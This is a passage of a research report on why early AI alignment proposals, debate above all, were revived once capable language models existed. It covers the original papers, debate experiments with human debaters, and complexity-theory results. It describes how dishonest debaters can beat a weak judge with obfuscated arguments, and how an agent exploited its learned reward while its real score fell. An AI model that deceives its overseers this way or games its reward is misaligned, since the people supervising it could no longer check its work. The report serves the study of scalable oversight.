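# What enabled revivals of old alignment proposals once capable language models existed

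## The old proposals, and how to tell a necessary condition from an incidental one

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Between about 2014 and 2021, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, a few universities and some non-profits proposed general methods for doing this. They were mostly thinking of systems far more capable than any they had, so they tested the methods on toy problems or not at all. Once language models could hold an argument in ordinary prose, researchers revived several of the proposals but not others. Working out why takes care, because much else in the field changed at about the same time.

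Most of the proposals assume reinforcement learning, a way of training in which a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for them. Designers can write the reward rule by hand or have a program learn it from people's ratings, an approach called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Either way, the system learns to earn reward, and the behavior that earns it may not be what anyone wanted.

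### The seven proposals

Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all address the problem of a supervisor who cannot tell whether a piece of work is good. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave the name "scalable oversight" to a fairly narrow version of this problem, in which checking is possible but takes too much time or money to do often. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot should throw out stray candy wrappers but set aside stray phones, and it cannot ask the office staff about every object. The term now covers any method by which a weaker supervisor can reliably judge or train a stronger AI system, including on questions the supervisor could not answer alone.

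In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, who decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, illustrated it with a choice of holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point they can settle, rather than survey everything relevant to the choice. Each debater wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and his co-authors treated this claim as an empirical question and tested it only in a small game with images of handwritten digits.

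The usual baseline in experiments on debate is consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer before the judge, with no opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time, which they meant as a worst case of training on human ratings, where a system can learn to sound right to raters who cannot check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to ordinary use of AI, in which a person often has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it.

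Amplification divides a hard question between a person and copies of a model. The person splits the question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, intended it for tasks "beyond human scale", such as managing the security of a large computer network, which no single person can do or even judge. The idea was widely shared by 2020, when many of the schemes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* built on it.

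*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, which applies a similar idea to rating work. A user trains an agent with feedback, and that agent helps the user rate a more capable one. For example, a user who wants an AI system to write a fantasy novel cannot read every draft, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the characters. Leike and colleagues described their method as an instance of amplification.

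Approval-based training addresses a different worry, that agents will competently pursue a wrong goal. Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the debate and amplification papers, suggested in 2014 that an agent could take whichever action its overseer would rate highest after long thought. With a careless overseer, such an agent would do mediocre work but have little reason to work against anybody. The drawback is that at chess, for example, it would play the moves that look good to the overseer, which are not always good. *MONA* (2025) turns the idea into a training rule that rewards each step for how promising the overseer judges it to be, not for its later outcome.

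An impact penalty lowers an agent's score for changing its surroundings more than a cautious default action would. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) noted that an AI could satisfy the goal "filter spam" by shutting down the internet. Listing every forbidden act seemed hopeless to them, so they proposed penalising differences from a world in which the AI had never been switched on. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measured how much each action, compared with doing nothing at that moment, changed the agent's ability to pursue other goals, even randomly chosen ones. They tested this in gridworlds, which are simulated boards of a few squares. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) still listed defining low impact as an unsolved problem.

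Quantilization limits how hard an agent optimises. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, proposed it in 2015 for objectives that leave something out, as when an agent trying to make money on the stock market causes a crash on the way. A quantilizer starts from a range of actions, such as those a person might plausibly perform, ranks them by expected value and picks at random from the top tenth instead of taking the best. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected harm is then at most ten times that of drawing from the whole range, because no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it would be in that draw.

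Assistance games start from the fact that people misstate what they want, as King Midas did. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described a game in which a human and a robot are both rewarded according to an objective that only the human knows. The robot therefore does best by watching the human and asking questions, and the human does best by teaching. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the game to several people with different wishes, some of whom may gain by misleading the robot.

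### What counts as a revival

A revival is renewed work on a proposal after a period with little or none. It may be experimental, when researchers run new tests; theoretical, when they prove new results; or practical, when developers use the method to train or deploy a system. These kinds of work have different requirements. A theorist needs a precise definition and time. The formal analyses of debate that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites are proofs, which hold whether or not any machine can conduct a debate. Language models may well have given theorists a reason to care, but that doesn't mean the proofs depended on them.

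Experimental work on an old proposal can also be well under way before anyone uses the proposal in practice. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) staged debates between already trained models and measured how often a weaker model, acting as judge, picked the right answer. They said this gave no direct evidence on debate as a training method, which is what Irving and his co-authors had proposed it for. The conditions that make experiments on a proposal possible may therefore fall far short of what is needed to put it into practice.

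Some cases are hard to classify. Work on assistance games appeared in 2016 and 2020, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still builds on the same formal game. This may be a revival, or theorists may never have stopped working on the proposal. Kenton and colleagues point out that other researchers have models debate to improve translation or arithmetic. This report does not count that work as a revival of the 2018 debate proposal because it is not about supervision by a weaker judge.

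### The candidate conditions

Five explanations for the revivals are worth testing. Each appears below in a form that the record could contradict.

1. Cheap language-model testbeds. A testbed is the set of models, tasks and judges on which researchers try out a proposal. The claim is that experimental revivals had to wait until researchers could put language models in the various roles at a price that allowed many repetitions. A serious new experiment without them would count against it.
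2. Text tasks in which the judge knows less than the model. There may be an information asymmetry, where the debaters can read decisive material that the judge cannot, or a capability gap, where everyone sees the same material and the debaters reason about it better. If researchers revived a proposal on tasks with neither, the claim fails for that proposal. It looks doubtful from the start for impact penalties, which need no judge.
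3. Original authors in influential posts. On this account somebody who had written the proposal also had to command staff and computing power when it returned. A revival by outsiders would refute it.
4. New funding. Here the claim is that money from a new source had to arrive first, so a revival on an existing budget is the counterexample to look for.
5. Restatement as measurable benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed score. If a proposal returned only after someone had recast it in that form, the benchmark should be older than the revival.

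### How to test them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as examples of necessary conditions for human life, which could not exist without them. Similarly, a condition is necessary for a given kind of revival if that revival did not happen without it and could not have happened by another route. A condition is incidental if it was present but the revival would still have happened had it been absent or replaced. A list of dates cannot show that a revival could not have happened another way, so several tests are needed.

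One clear revival without the condition refutes the claim that it was necessary, so the revivals are the first cases to check. Political scientists often warn against choosing cases by their outcome, but *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* makes an exception for hypotheses about necessary conditions. Dormant proposals cannot refute such a hypothesis, but they can show that the condition was not sufficient. If a proposal had the condition and stayed dormant, something else must have been missing. If every proposal had it, revived or dormant, the condition may be necessary, as electricity is, but it does not explain why only some proposals were revived.

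It is harder to judge whether a condition could have been met by a substitute. Michael and colleagues recruited nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, and used human debaters as stand-ins for future AI systems. So an experiment on debate does not strictly need a language model as the debater, only someone who argues well. Whether a condition looks replaceable depends a great deal on how narrowly it is described, since a particular model can nearly always be replaced but "a competent debater" probably cannot. It also depends on the scale of the study. The human debates took from February to August 2023 to collect, whereas Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to language models across nine tasks. People could replace models in the first kind of study, but it is hard to see how they could in the second.

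The order of events can also rule out some conditions. A condition that arrived after a revival had begun cannot have been necessary for it to begin, though it may have kept the work going. Arriving earlier doesn't show that a condition was necessary, because incidental conditions can also come first.

To apply the tests to an invented case, suppose a town's bakers gave up three loaves in the 1950s, each of which needs a night in a cool place. Around 2000, the bakeries start buying refrigerators, the council starts paying grants, and two of the loaves return. One returns in a shop with a refrigerator and a grant, and the other in a shop with neither, where the baker uses a stone cellar. The third stays forgotten, although the shop that holds the recipe has both a refrigerator and a grant. The grant and the refrigerator were incidental, since one loaf returned without them. A cool place was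 probably necessary, since both successful bakers had one and the dough spoils without it, but it was not sufficient, since the third shop had one too. In 2003 the council founds a prize for old loaves. The prize cannot explain why the two loaves returned, because they returned before it existed, even if every newspaper article about them mentions it. A historian who only wanted to print the recipes would have needed none of these things.

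The seven proposals are a small sample, and they are not independent. *What just happened?*, a history of the field by a former OpenAI researcher, describes amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling as "maybe-probably-equivalent", and Christiano and Amodei each co-authored two of the three. If all three had returned together, that might count as little more than one observation.

The conditions also arrived together, and some may have produced others. According to the same history, Christiano, Irving, Leike and Amodei moved into work on human feedback for language models, and Amodei pushed for larger models partly on the ground that alignment research needed them. The history's author is a severe critic of that turn and sometimes relies on memory and guesses about motive, so the account of why people acted deserves some caution. But if it is even roughly right, the original authors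 helped build the testbeds on which others later tried their proposals. Influential posts and cheap models would then be part of the same causal chain, and counting cases could not show which of them mattered.

Revived ideas are easier to notice than dormant ones because later papers cite the original proposal. An idea that returned under a new name may look abandoned. Recollections have the same bias, because people tend to remember the obstacles that later fell. Writing from the time is better evidence of what the obstacles were, since the authors did not yet know which of their proposals would come back.

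## What the original authors said was missing

The most useful sources are writings from 2018 and early 2019 on debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling, which describe what researchers had tested and what they would rather have tested. The work on debate states most clearly that language models were too weak at the time. The work on the other two proposals mentions this in passing or sets out plans to start without language models.

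### A debate in pixels

Irving and colleagues wanted a person to judge a conversation in ordinary language between two agents. They did not try it, because dialogue models were "far from human performance" and hard even to evaluate. They also lacked debaters that could outthink a person, so they gave the debaters information that the judge did not have, replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The information asymmetry in later debate experiments goes back to this 2018 workaround.

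Their experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters see the whole image, but the judge sees only the pixels they reveal. One debater names the true digit and the other a false one, and they take turns revealing pixels, six or four in total. They cannot lie about a pixel, but they can choose pixels that mislead. The judge is a small image classifier trained on randomly chosen pixels, and it picks whichever of the two digits fits the revealed pixels better.

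With six random pixels, the judge alone identified 59.4% of the images. When the debaters chose the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The judge had only two digits to choose from in each debate, but the researchers played a game for each of the nine possible lies and gave the liar the image if any of them worked. Much of the gain came from making the liar name a digit in advance. Without this requirement, any wrong answer by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and accuracy was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

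Some of the remaining errors came from the rules. The liar could often pass off a 5 as an 8, probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them. The honest debater could not point to the blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

This is decent evidence that honesty can have an advantage when nobody can fake the underlying facts. It shows little about whether a model can learn to debate, because the debaters were an untrained search program that tried ten thousand continuations before each move, with full access to the judge.

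Irving and his co-authors also built a website where people could play a similar game. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, argue about it in words, and may each reveal one pixel to the judge. If the honest player says a spot is the cat's green eye and the liar says it is a blade of grass, the honest player can reply that grass would also show green above or below the spot. The honest player usually won in informal play, but the authors left a formal experiment for later.

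They ended with five kinds of further work:

- theory that allows for judges who make mistakes
- experiments with people on moral questions
- simple games that imitate some property of human judges
- debate in natural language, "as soon as possible"
- research on combining debate with other safety methods

Only the natural-language debates clearly depended on better language models, and the authors thought a narrower kind of dialogue might be enough even for those. They said explicitly that the experiments on moral questions did not need to wait.

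Several of their other worries had little to do with language. People tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion. Training might also cycle. Once both debaters learned to be honest, they could forget how to catch lies, and whichever one started lying again would then win.

### People in place of machines

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, still thought machine learning "too primitive" for many interesting debates. But they argued that research on the human side of the problem should not wait for it to improve, and proposed an experiment without machine learning, in which people act as the debaters. The experimenter picks a question with a known answer and tells one debater to defend the truth and the other to lie. A third person, who does not know the subject, decides between them. The experiment tests whether honesty is the winning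 strategy for a given task and judge.

Good tasks for testing debate with people are hard to find. The false answer has to be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. The judge needs some facts to check, but neither debater should be able to write out a complete proof within the word limit. Incidental cues, such as tone of voice, should not give the liar away. In the photograph game, for example, a judge could ruin the test by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, because few people can invent details that fast. Subject experts may also be poor liars, while an AI system might lie well, so testing with experts could make debate look safer than it is.

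Irving and Askell had tried a few debates of this kind on theoretical computer science and offered them as illustrations rather than data. The liar won one of them because the judge, a layperson, had misunderstood the question and could not speak, so the honest debater never found out. A better debater would not necessarily have noticed the misunderstanding either. In the next debate, about how fast a quantum computer could solve a standard class of logic problems, judges could ask questions, and every judge picked the honest side.

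Irving and Askell also suggested that debate amplifies a judge's existing tendencies. A judge who drops a bias once someone points it out would reach better answers than they could alone, while a judge who enjoys having a bias confirmed would reach worse ones, because debaters learn to say whatever wins. Debate would then work only above some threshold of judging ability. Irving and Askell called this only an intuition, and did not know which side of the threshold people fall on. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later found that debate improved on the baselines when the judge, a weak model, was above a certain level of capability. If that holds generally, an experiment run entirely on language models needs a fairly capable judge as well as capable debaters.

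OpenAI hired a researcher, Beth Barnes, to run debate experiments with people, and the human debates of 2023 used the same approach. Irving and Askell wanted to measure judges against debaters who were already skilled, so researchers would have to find or train such people, and perhaps do so again whenever the task changed. Experiments with people also cannot show whether training on debate would make a machine honest.

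About two weeks later, Irving described a third option in a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He said the team had used images because they were easier and was now trying to move into language. He thought language models were getting good enough for very short debates with a question, an answer and a single objection. The objecting debater might only have to point at a suspicious word. So "too primitive" meant too primitive for long arguments, which Irving expected to work up to gradually.

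He also worried about a problem that better debaters would not solve. The method relies on judging being easier than debating. If an artificial judge had to reach human level before anyone could train the debaters, its makers would first have to align the judge by some other means.

### Amplification and reward modelling

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five puzzles about numbers and graphs. In one, a table maps each of 64 items to an item in the same set, and the model must find where a given item ends up after a number of steps, such as 40. A 40-step question can be split into two 20-step questions, with the second starting where the first ends. The model starts by answering at random. It first learns the questions that need almost no splitting, then uses those answers to learn progressively longer ones.

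The method worked on all five puzzles, almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. But the questions were split by a program the researchers had written, not by a person as in the original idea. Christiano and his co-authors acknowledged that the results therefore did not show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks.

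"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" mentions language models only in saying that realistic tasks would probably need far more demonstrations, because imitating the person who splits the questions might take, for example, "a high-quality language model". This is weaker evidence that language models were missing than the debate paper gives. The larger unknown was how well people could split questions and reassemble the answers, which researchers could study without any model. According to Irving and Askell, the AI safety organisation Ought was already having teams of people do this.

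Leike and colleagues called their agenda "shovel-ready", meaning work could begin without waiting for anything new, and planned to start with video games and simulated environments. A game already has a score, so researchers can hide it from the agent, use it to generate artificial feedback, and check at the end whether the agent learned what the score rewards. Natural language was one of ten approaches they discussed for the difficulties they foresaw, mainly as a convenient way for people to give feedback. They were more concerned that an agent would exploit mistakes in what the system had learned about the user's wishes. In one Atari experiment they reproduced, the agent's learned reward kept rising while its real score collapsed.

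All this concerned ordinary reward modelling, however. The list of projects that were ready to start did not include the recursive version, in which assistants help the user to judge. The main examples of that version were two hypothetical texts, a fantasy novel and a research paper. The recursive version probably needed language models more than its authors said.

### What they said afterwards

By mid-2022 Irving was leading a team at DeepMind that worked with large language models. Filan (2022) asked him in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* what had happened to debate, and Irving answered that he was still building towards it and had not yet implemented the full system. One missing piece was a way for judges to talk during a debate, which he now thought necessary, as the trials with people had suggested. Another was long and careful instructions for human raters, and he considered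 writing these a research task in itself.

Debaters also needed evidence to cite, because an argument has to end in something the judge can check, and few useful facts are known to everybody. So his team had trained a model to support its answers with word-for-word quotations from web pages.

Irving had some of the largest language models and still could not run long debates, which is evidence against the view that debate was only waiting for language models. But the models may not have been good enough yet. Irving described them as able to do many things but unreliable at most of them. It is unclear from his account how much of the delay was due to weak models and how much to the missing pieces.

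At OpenAI, Irving, Christiano and Amodei worked on safety methods through thought experiments and toy models until they reached methods that required people and machines to talk problems through. Irving said he started working on language because they needed real language to find out whether these methods worked. This fits the suggestion in the critical history that the three helped create the conditions for debate's return.

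Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* appeared in November 2024, after two groups had reported successful debates between language models. Julian Michael, a researcher at New York University who had worked on debates between people, said one group had got its models "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results". He was crediting the group's work on the models as well as the models themselves. The article adds in an aside that language models before GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, were too weak for experiments on debate.

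The aside matches what Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018, so the obstacle was already recognised then. But the article describes Irving and Askell's essay only as a call to study human judgement and leaves out their plan to have people stand in for the AI debaters, so a reader would conclude that nothing could be done until the models improved.

The evidence about debate is limited partly because it comes mostly from one person. Irving co-wrote both early documents and gave all but one of the interviews, so their agreement over six years shows that he was consistent, but not that several people reached the same view independently. Authors who have only a toy experiment to report also have a reason to blame the technology.

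Of the early complaints, the lack of machines that could argue in prose is the most likely to have held up machine experiments, because machines can't debate in prose without that ability. Biased judges and unstable training might lead a debate to the wrong answer, but researchers can start experiments before solving either problem, and experiments may be the best way to study them.

By 2024 researchers had better debaters, but many of their tests still relied on hiding something from the judge, as they had when models were weak. Irving told Quanta Magazine that year that the debaters in the new experiments knew more than their judges, and that tasks requiring reasoning might be different.

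None of these authors named money as the obstacle. Irving and Askell even suggested that spending more might solve the shortage of expert debaters, because machine learning was a well-funded field. This is only weak evidence that money wasn't an obstacle, since researchers seldom complain about their budgets in print. Irving and Askell came closer to asking for a benchmark. They noted that research on forecasting had depended on a large collection of good questions, and they expected it to be just as hard to measure how well people judge debates.

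## Theoretical work on debate since 2018

The 2018 debate paper called for further work on theory that allows for judges who make mistakes. Proving a theorem doesn't require a language model, so theoretical work directly tests the claim that old proposals could not be revived until testbeds existed.

### Debate and PSPACE

The original debate paper already contained a theorem. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. The debaters had unlimited computing power and played perfectly. What the judge can settle then depends on how many turns the debaters get:

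- With no debaters, the judge can settle only what a fast algorithm can solve unaided. Computer scientists call this class of problems P.
- With one debater, who proposes an answer for the judge to check, the class is NP. It contains problems whose solutions are easy to check once somebody has found them, as with a sudoku.
- With a proposal from Alice and a reply from Bob, the judge can settle whether Alice has a move that survives every possible reply.
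- With a number of turns that grows polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve in a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

The proof is two sentences long because a textbook theorem shows that every PSPACE problem can be expressed as such an exchange of moves.

Irving and his co-authors illustrated the result by counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She must also say how many there are up to 8. If she gives the true number, four, her total requires three between 9 and 16, where there are only two. Bob points to that half, and she has to split it again. She correctly says there is one prime between 9 and 12, so she needs two between 13 and 16. Bob points there, and she correctly says there is one in 13 and 14, so she needs another in 15 and 16. After one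 more split she is defending a single number, say 15, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For numbers of up to a hundred digits, about 330 such splits would be enough, whereas no computer could finish counting the primes by checking one number at a time.

Alice's best strategy is therefore to tell the truth from the start. But Bob must know at every split which half contains the lie, and with numbers that large, this would take an implausible amount of computing power. Irving and his co-authors called the result an analogy and did not expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

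### Obfuscated arguments

The assumption of unlimited power caused trouble in debates between people. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates about physics problems, such as how an iceberg or a ball on a string behaves. The judges were online workers who had passed a reasoning test but failed at least one easy physics question, so that the debate problems would be hard for them.

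Dishonest debaters could dodge questions or change the meaning of their words later, so the researchers changed the rules. Under one new rule, cross-examination, a debater can question a saved copy of the opponent that does not know how the debate continued. People can't be copied, so one workaround was to question a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. In theory, cross-examination also extended the problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to a larger complexity class, NEXP. But Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for one dishonest tactic.

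In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater gives a long argument in which nearly every step is true, and neither side can find the false one. For example, 8,633 is not prime, because it equals 89 times 97. A dishonest debater could argue that it is prime by making four claims: it has no factor from 2 to 23, none from 24 to 46, none from 47 to 69 and none from 70 to 92. (These ranges are enough because any number that is not prime has a factor greater than 1 and no larger than its square root.) Only the last claim is false, and anyone can discover that with such a small number. For a suitable number of 600 digits, a quick test can show that it is not prime without revealing its factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. If the dishonest debater makes four similar claims about that number, both debaters know that one is false, but neither knows which.

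An honest debater who cannot locate the mistake in a long, flawed argument can only reply that there must be one somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument, and a judge who checks a few steps will probably find them all true in both cases.

Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might see through the factoring example, since searching for factors is much harder than running the test. But they also gave a general recipe, in which a debater defending a false answer picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then my answer". Exactly one of these claims is false. Splitting both in the same way gives four claims, and ten rounds of splitting give 1,024, still with only one false. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been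 studying.

This greatly reduced what researchers could expect from debate. If the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with that power, which correspond to the class MA in the formal analogy. Experts often have good reason to be confident in an answer even when they cannot write out a full argument that a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate would reach such answers, but now thought that hope "overly optimistic".

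### Doubly-efficient debate

The next major result came from Google DeepMind. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) limited the work of the honest debater as well as that of the judge. They modelled human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns yes or no for any query. Well-known theorems in computer science show how a weak verifier can check one powerful but untrusted prover, but they fail when the computation consults a black box. Having two provers compete avoids this problem.

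The basic protocol is simple, as the team explained in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024):

1. Alice carries out the task and writes down every step, including a prediction of what a person would say wherever the task calls for judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, with at most one question to a person.

One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions exclude studies with clear flaws in their methods, and deciding which studies have such flaws is a matter of judgement. In the version of debate for uncertain judgements, Alice might predict that three quarters of raters would see a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of raters, and Alice wins if the share who see one is close enough to three quarters.

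If the task takes T steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more steps, on the order of T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions people must answer does not grow with T, but when their answers vary, it grows with the square of K, which measures how much small errors in the predicted judgements can change the final result. The savings disappear once K approaches the square root of T.

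The main limitation is that Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. A model may answer correctly because of patterns it learned from an enormous amount of text, and spelling out the reasons might take too long to be practical. The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up the shortcut that made them possible, which was to have debaters expand only the disputed part of an argument.

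The obfuscated arguments problem probably does not explain the whole gap between 2020 and 2023. Barnes and Christiano had already remarked that, with enough computing power, both debaters could write out their full proofs and a model could check every step. The 2023 protocol is close to that idea, though it needed precise definitions, a proof and a way to handle uncertain judgements. A theorist could plausibly have started on it in 2021. By then Barnes and Christiano were thinking about a different approach, which relied on how models generalise from data. A lack of people working on the theory may explain the delay just as well as the theory's difficulty does.

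Theorists were clearly stuck on debates that expand only the disputed part. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes one attempted solution, in which a debater, Bob, multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of his opponent, Alice, about the factors of the result. If she again claims that there are none, he can prove her wrong because he knows them. But for some problems nobody can produce a realistic question together with its answer, and the researchers had no general solution. Better language models would not obviously have helped.

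### Prover-estimator debate

A year later some of the same researchers had a different protocol, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave the two debaters different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how probable it is that each subclaim is true.
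3. Alice picks one subclaim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she bet in the right direction, and loses if she bet in the wrong one. Before the last round, Bob's error is the difference between his probability for a claim and the probability implied by his probabilities for its parts. In the last round, it is the difference between his probability for the claim and the human verdict.

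In the case of the 600-digit number, Bob knows that one of the four claims is false but not which, so he gives each a three-quarters probability of being true. Suppose a judge could check the chosen claim straight away. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so if she bets that three quarters is too low, she gains a quarter three times in four and loses three quarters once in four, for an average gain of zero.

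Brown-Cohen and his co-authors proved two guarantees. First, an honest Alice can secure a positive average payoff whatever Bob does, provided she has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it correctly. Second, for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob, with computing power not too far above hers, who keeps her from gaining on average from wrong answers.

Stability means that small errors in the subclaims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρ times ε, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works. Removing the majority would mean overturning two of the eight, or a quarter of them, so ρ is 4. In a proof with twelve steps that must all be right, one error is enough to break the proof, so ρ is 12. The difference grows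 each time the subclaims are split further. With three levels of splitting, trainers would need on the order of 64 debates to get a useful signal in the first case and 1,728 in the second.

If the only argument Alice can find for a true answer is unstable, she loses. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors consider this an error on the side of safety, because their protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. But the honest arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano were often unstable, since they were long chains in which any mistake would make the whole argument fail. The protocol prevents obfuscated lies from winning, but it does not make those honest arguments usable.

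The result is also limited in practice, because the bound on Bob's work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him needs the true answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find him some other way.

The first published version had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed the error, and joined the July 2026 version as co-authors.

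Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models with the protocol and did not get honest play. They used a model with only one billion parameters and trained the estimator directly on a stronger model's verdicts, so their result is weak evidence against the protocol. It shows, however, that the theorem came before any test of it.

### Theory in 2026

Three theoretical papers from 2026 question or extend different parts of this work. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. If one debater writes out a computation of a million elementary steps and the other names the step they dispute, the judge has to read only about 23 bits: 20 to identify the step and three to check it. As in the 2018 paper, the debaters are assumed to have unlimited computing power, so obfuscated arguments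 do not arise.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubted that two AI systems would be equally able and that one of them would be truthful. They proved that a single prover is enough for some tasks, such as those whose answer would stay the same even if 1% of the human judgements behind it were wrong. The prover commits cryptographically to all the judgements, and the verifier then checks about 200 at random. This result and the stability condition are both precise versions of Barnes and Christiano's 2020 suggestion that people could trust an argument that fails only if it has many flaws.

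A more basic objection is that all these results concern debaters who already know how to debate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn what convinces the judge. In each round they receive a question, propose an answer, argue about it and hear a verdict, but never learn the correct answer. Lechner and her colleagues counted how often the proposed answer is wrong.

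They found cases in which opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also examined the effect of a judge's errors. In ordinary learning of this type, k wrong labels add only a little more than k mistakes to a good learner's total. In some debates that would take d mistakes to learn with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts add on the order of d times k mistakes. This is worrying for a method meant for fallible human judges, though it is a worst-case result and does not show how common such debates are.

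Lechner and her co-authors also doubt that PSPACE is the right comparison. They expect AI systems to surpass people mainly by learning facts about the world, because no physical computer is likely to solve the hardest problems in classes like PSPACE.

### What the theorists needed

None of the five theoretical papers below depends on running a language model. The 2023 paper comes closest to a computer experiment, with one theorem verified by Lean, a proof-checking program.

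| Paper | AI systems in the introduction | Where the authors worked | Author from the 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023 | Language models, with drafting a law as the example | Google DeepMind | Irving |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025 | A system that writes software | Google DeepMind, UK AI Security Institute, two US universities | Irving |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2026 | Modern AI systems in general | Google DeepMind, UK AI Security Institute, two universities | Irving |
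| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | A language model that writes contracts | MIT | None |
| Lechner and colleagues, 2026 | AI systems more capable than people | Canadian universities and research institutes | None |

The theoretical revival of debate shows that not every revival needed a testbed. It did not need text tasks either, since theorists can assume a judge weaker than the debaters.

Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, also worked on the first three papers, and his involvement probably helped to restart the work. But others could plausibly have restarted it without him. Xinyi Chen and three co-authors, none of them from the 2018 paper, published a theory of learning in debate-like games in late 2023, at about the same time as the DeepMind paper. Outsiders have since corrected one of Irving's theorems and written papers of their own.

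Language models may still have been necessary indirectly, by giving theorists a reason to return to debate. The 2023 paper supports this, since it begins with what language models could do and explains its definitions in the same terms. For example, the debaters can predict human judgements because they learned about them in training, and cross-examining a copy means asking the same model again without the earlier messages. The 2018 theory treated the human judge as an ordinary algorithm. Language models may well have influenced which theorems the researchers chose to prove and when.

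Other researchers had already developed mathematics similar to that of debate for other reasons. Complexity theorists studied all-powerful provers arguing before a limited verifier in 1981, and competing provers again in 1997. In 2013, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum used a similar model to check the work of untrusted servers. Somebody interested in cloud computing could therefore have proved much of the theory of debate without language models, though they would have had less reason to include human judgement.

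## Debate experiments in which the judge cannot read the source text

An experimenter testing debate has to arrange for the debaters to know more than the judge, which a theorist can simply assume. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups created this gap using the same set of reading-comprehension questions. The debaters were first freelance writers, then competitive debaters, then language models, so comparing the experiments gives a fairly good idea of what a test of debate needs.

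### A story the judge has not read

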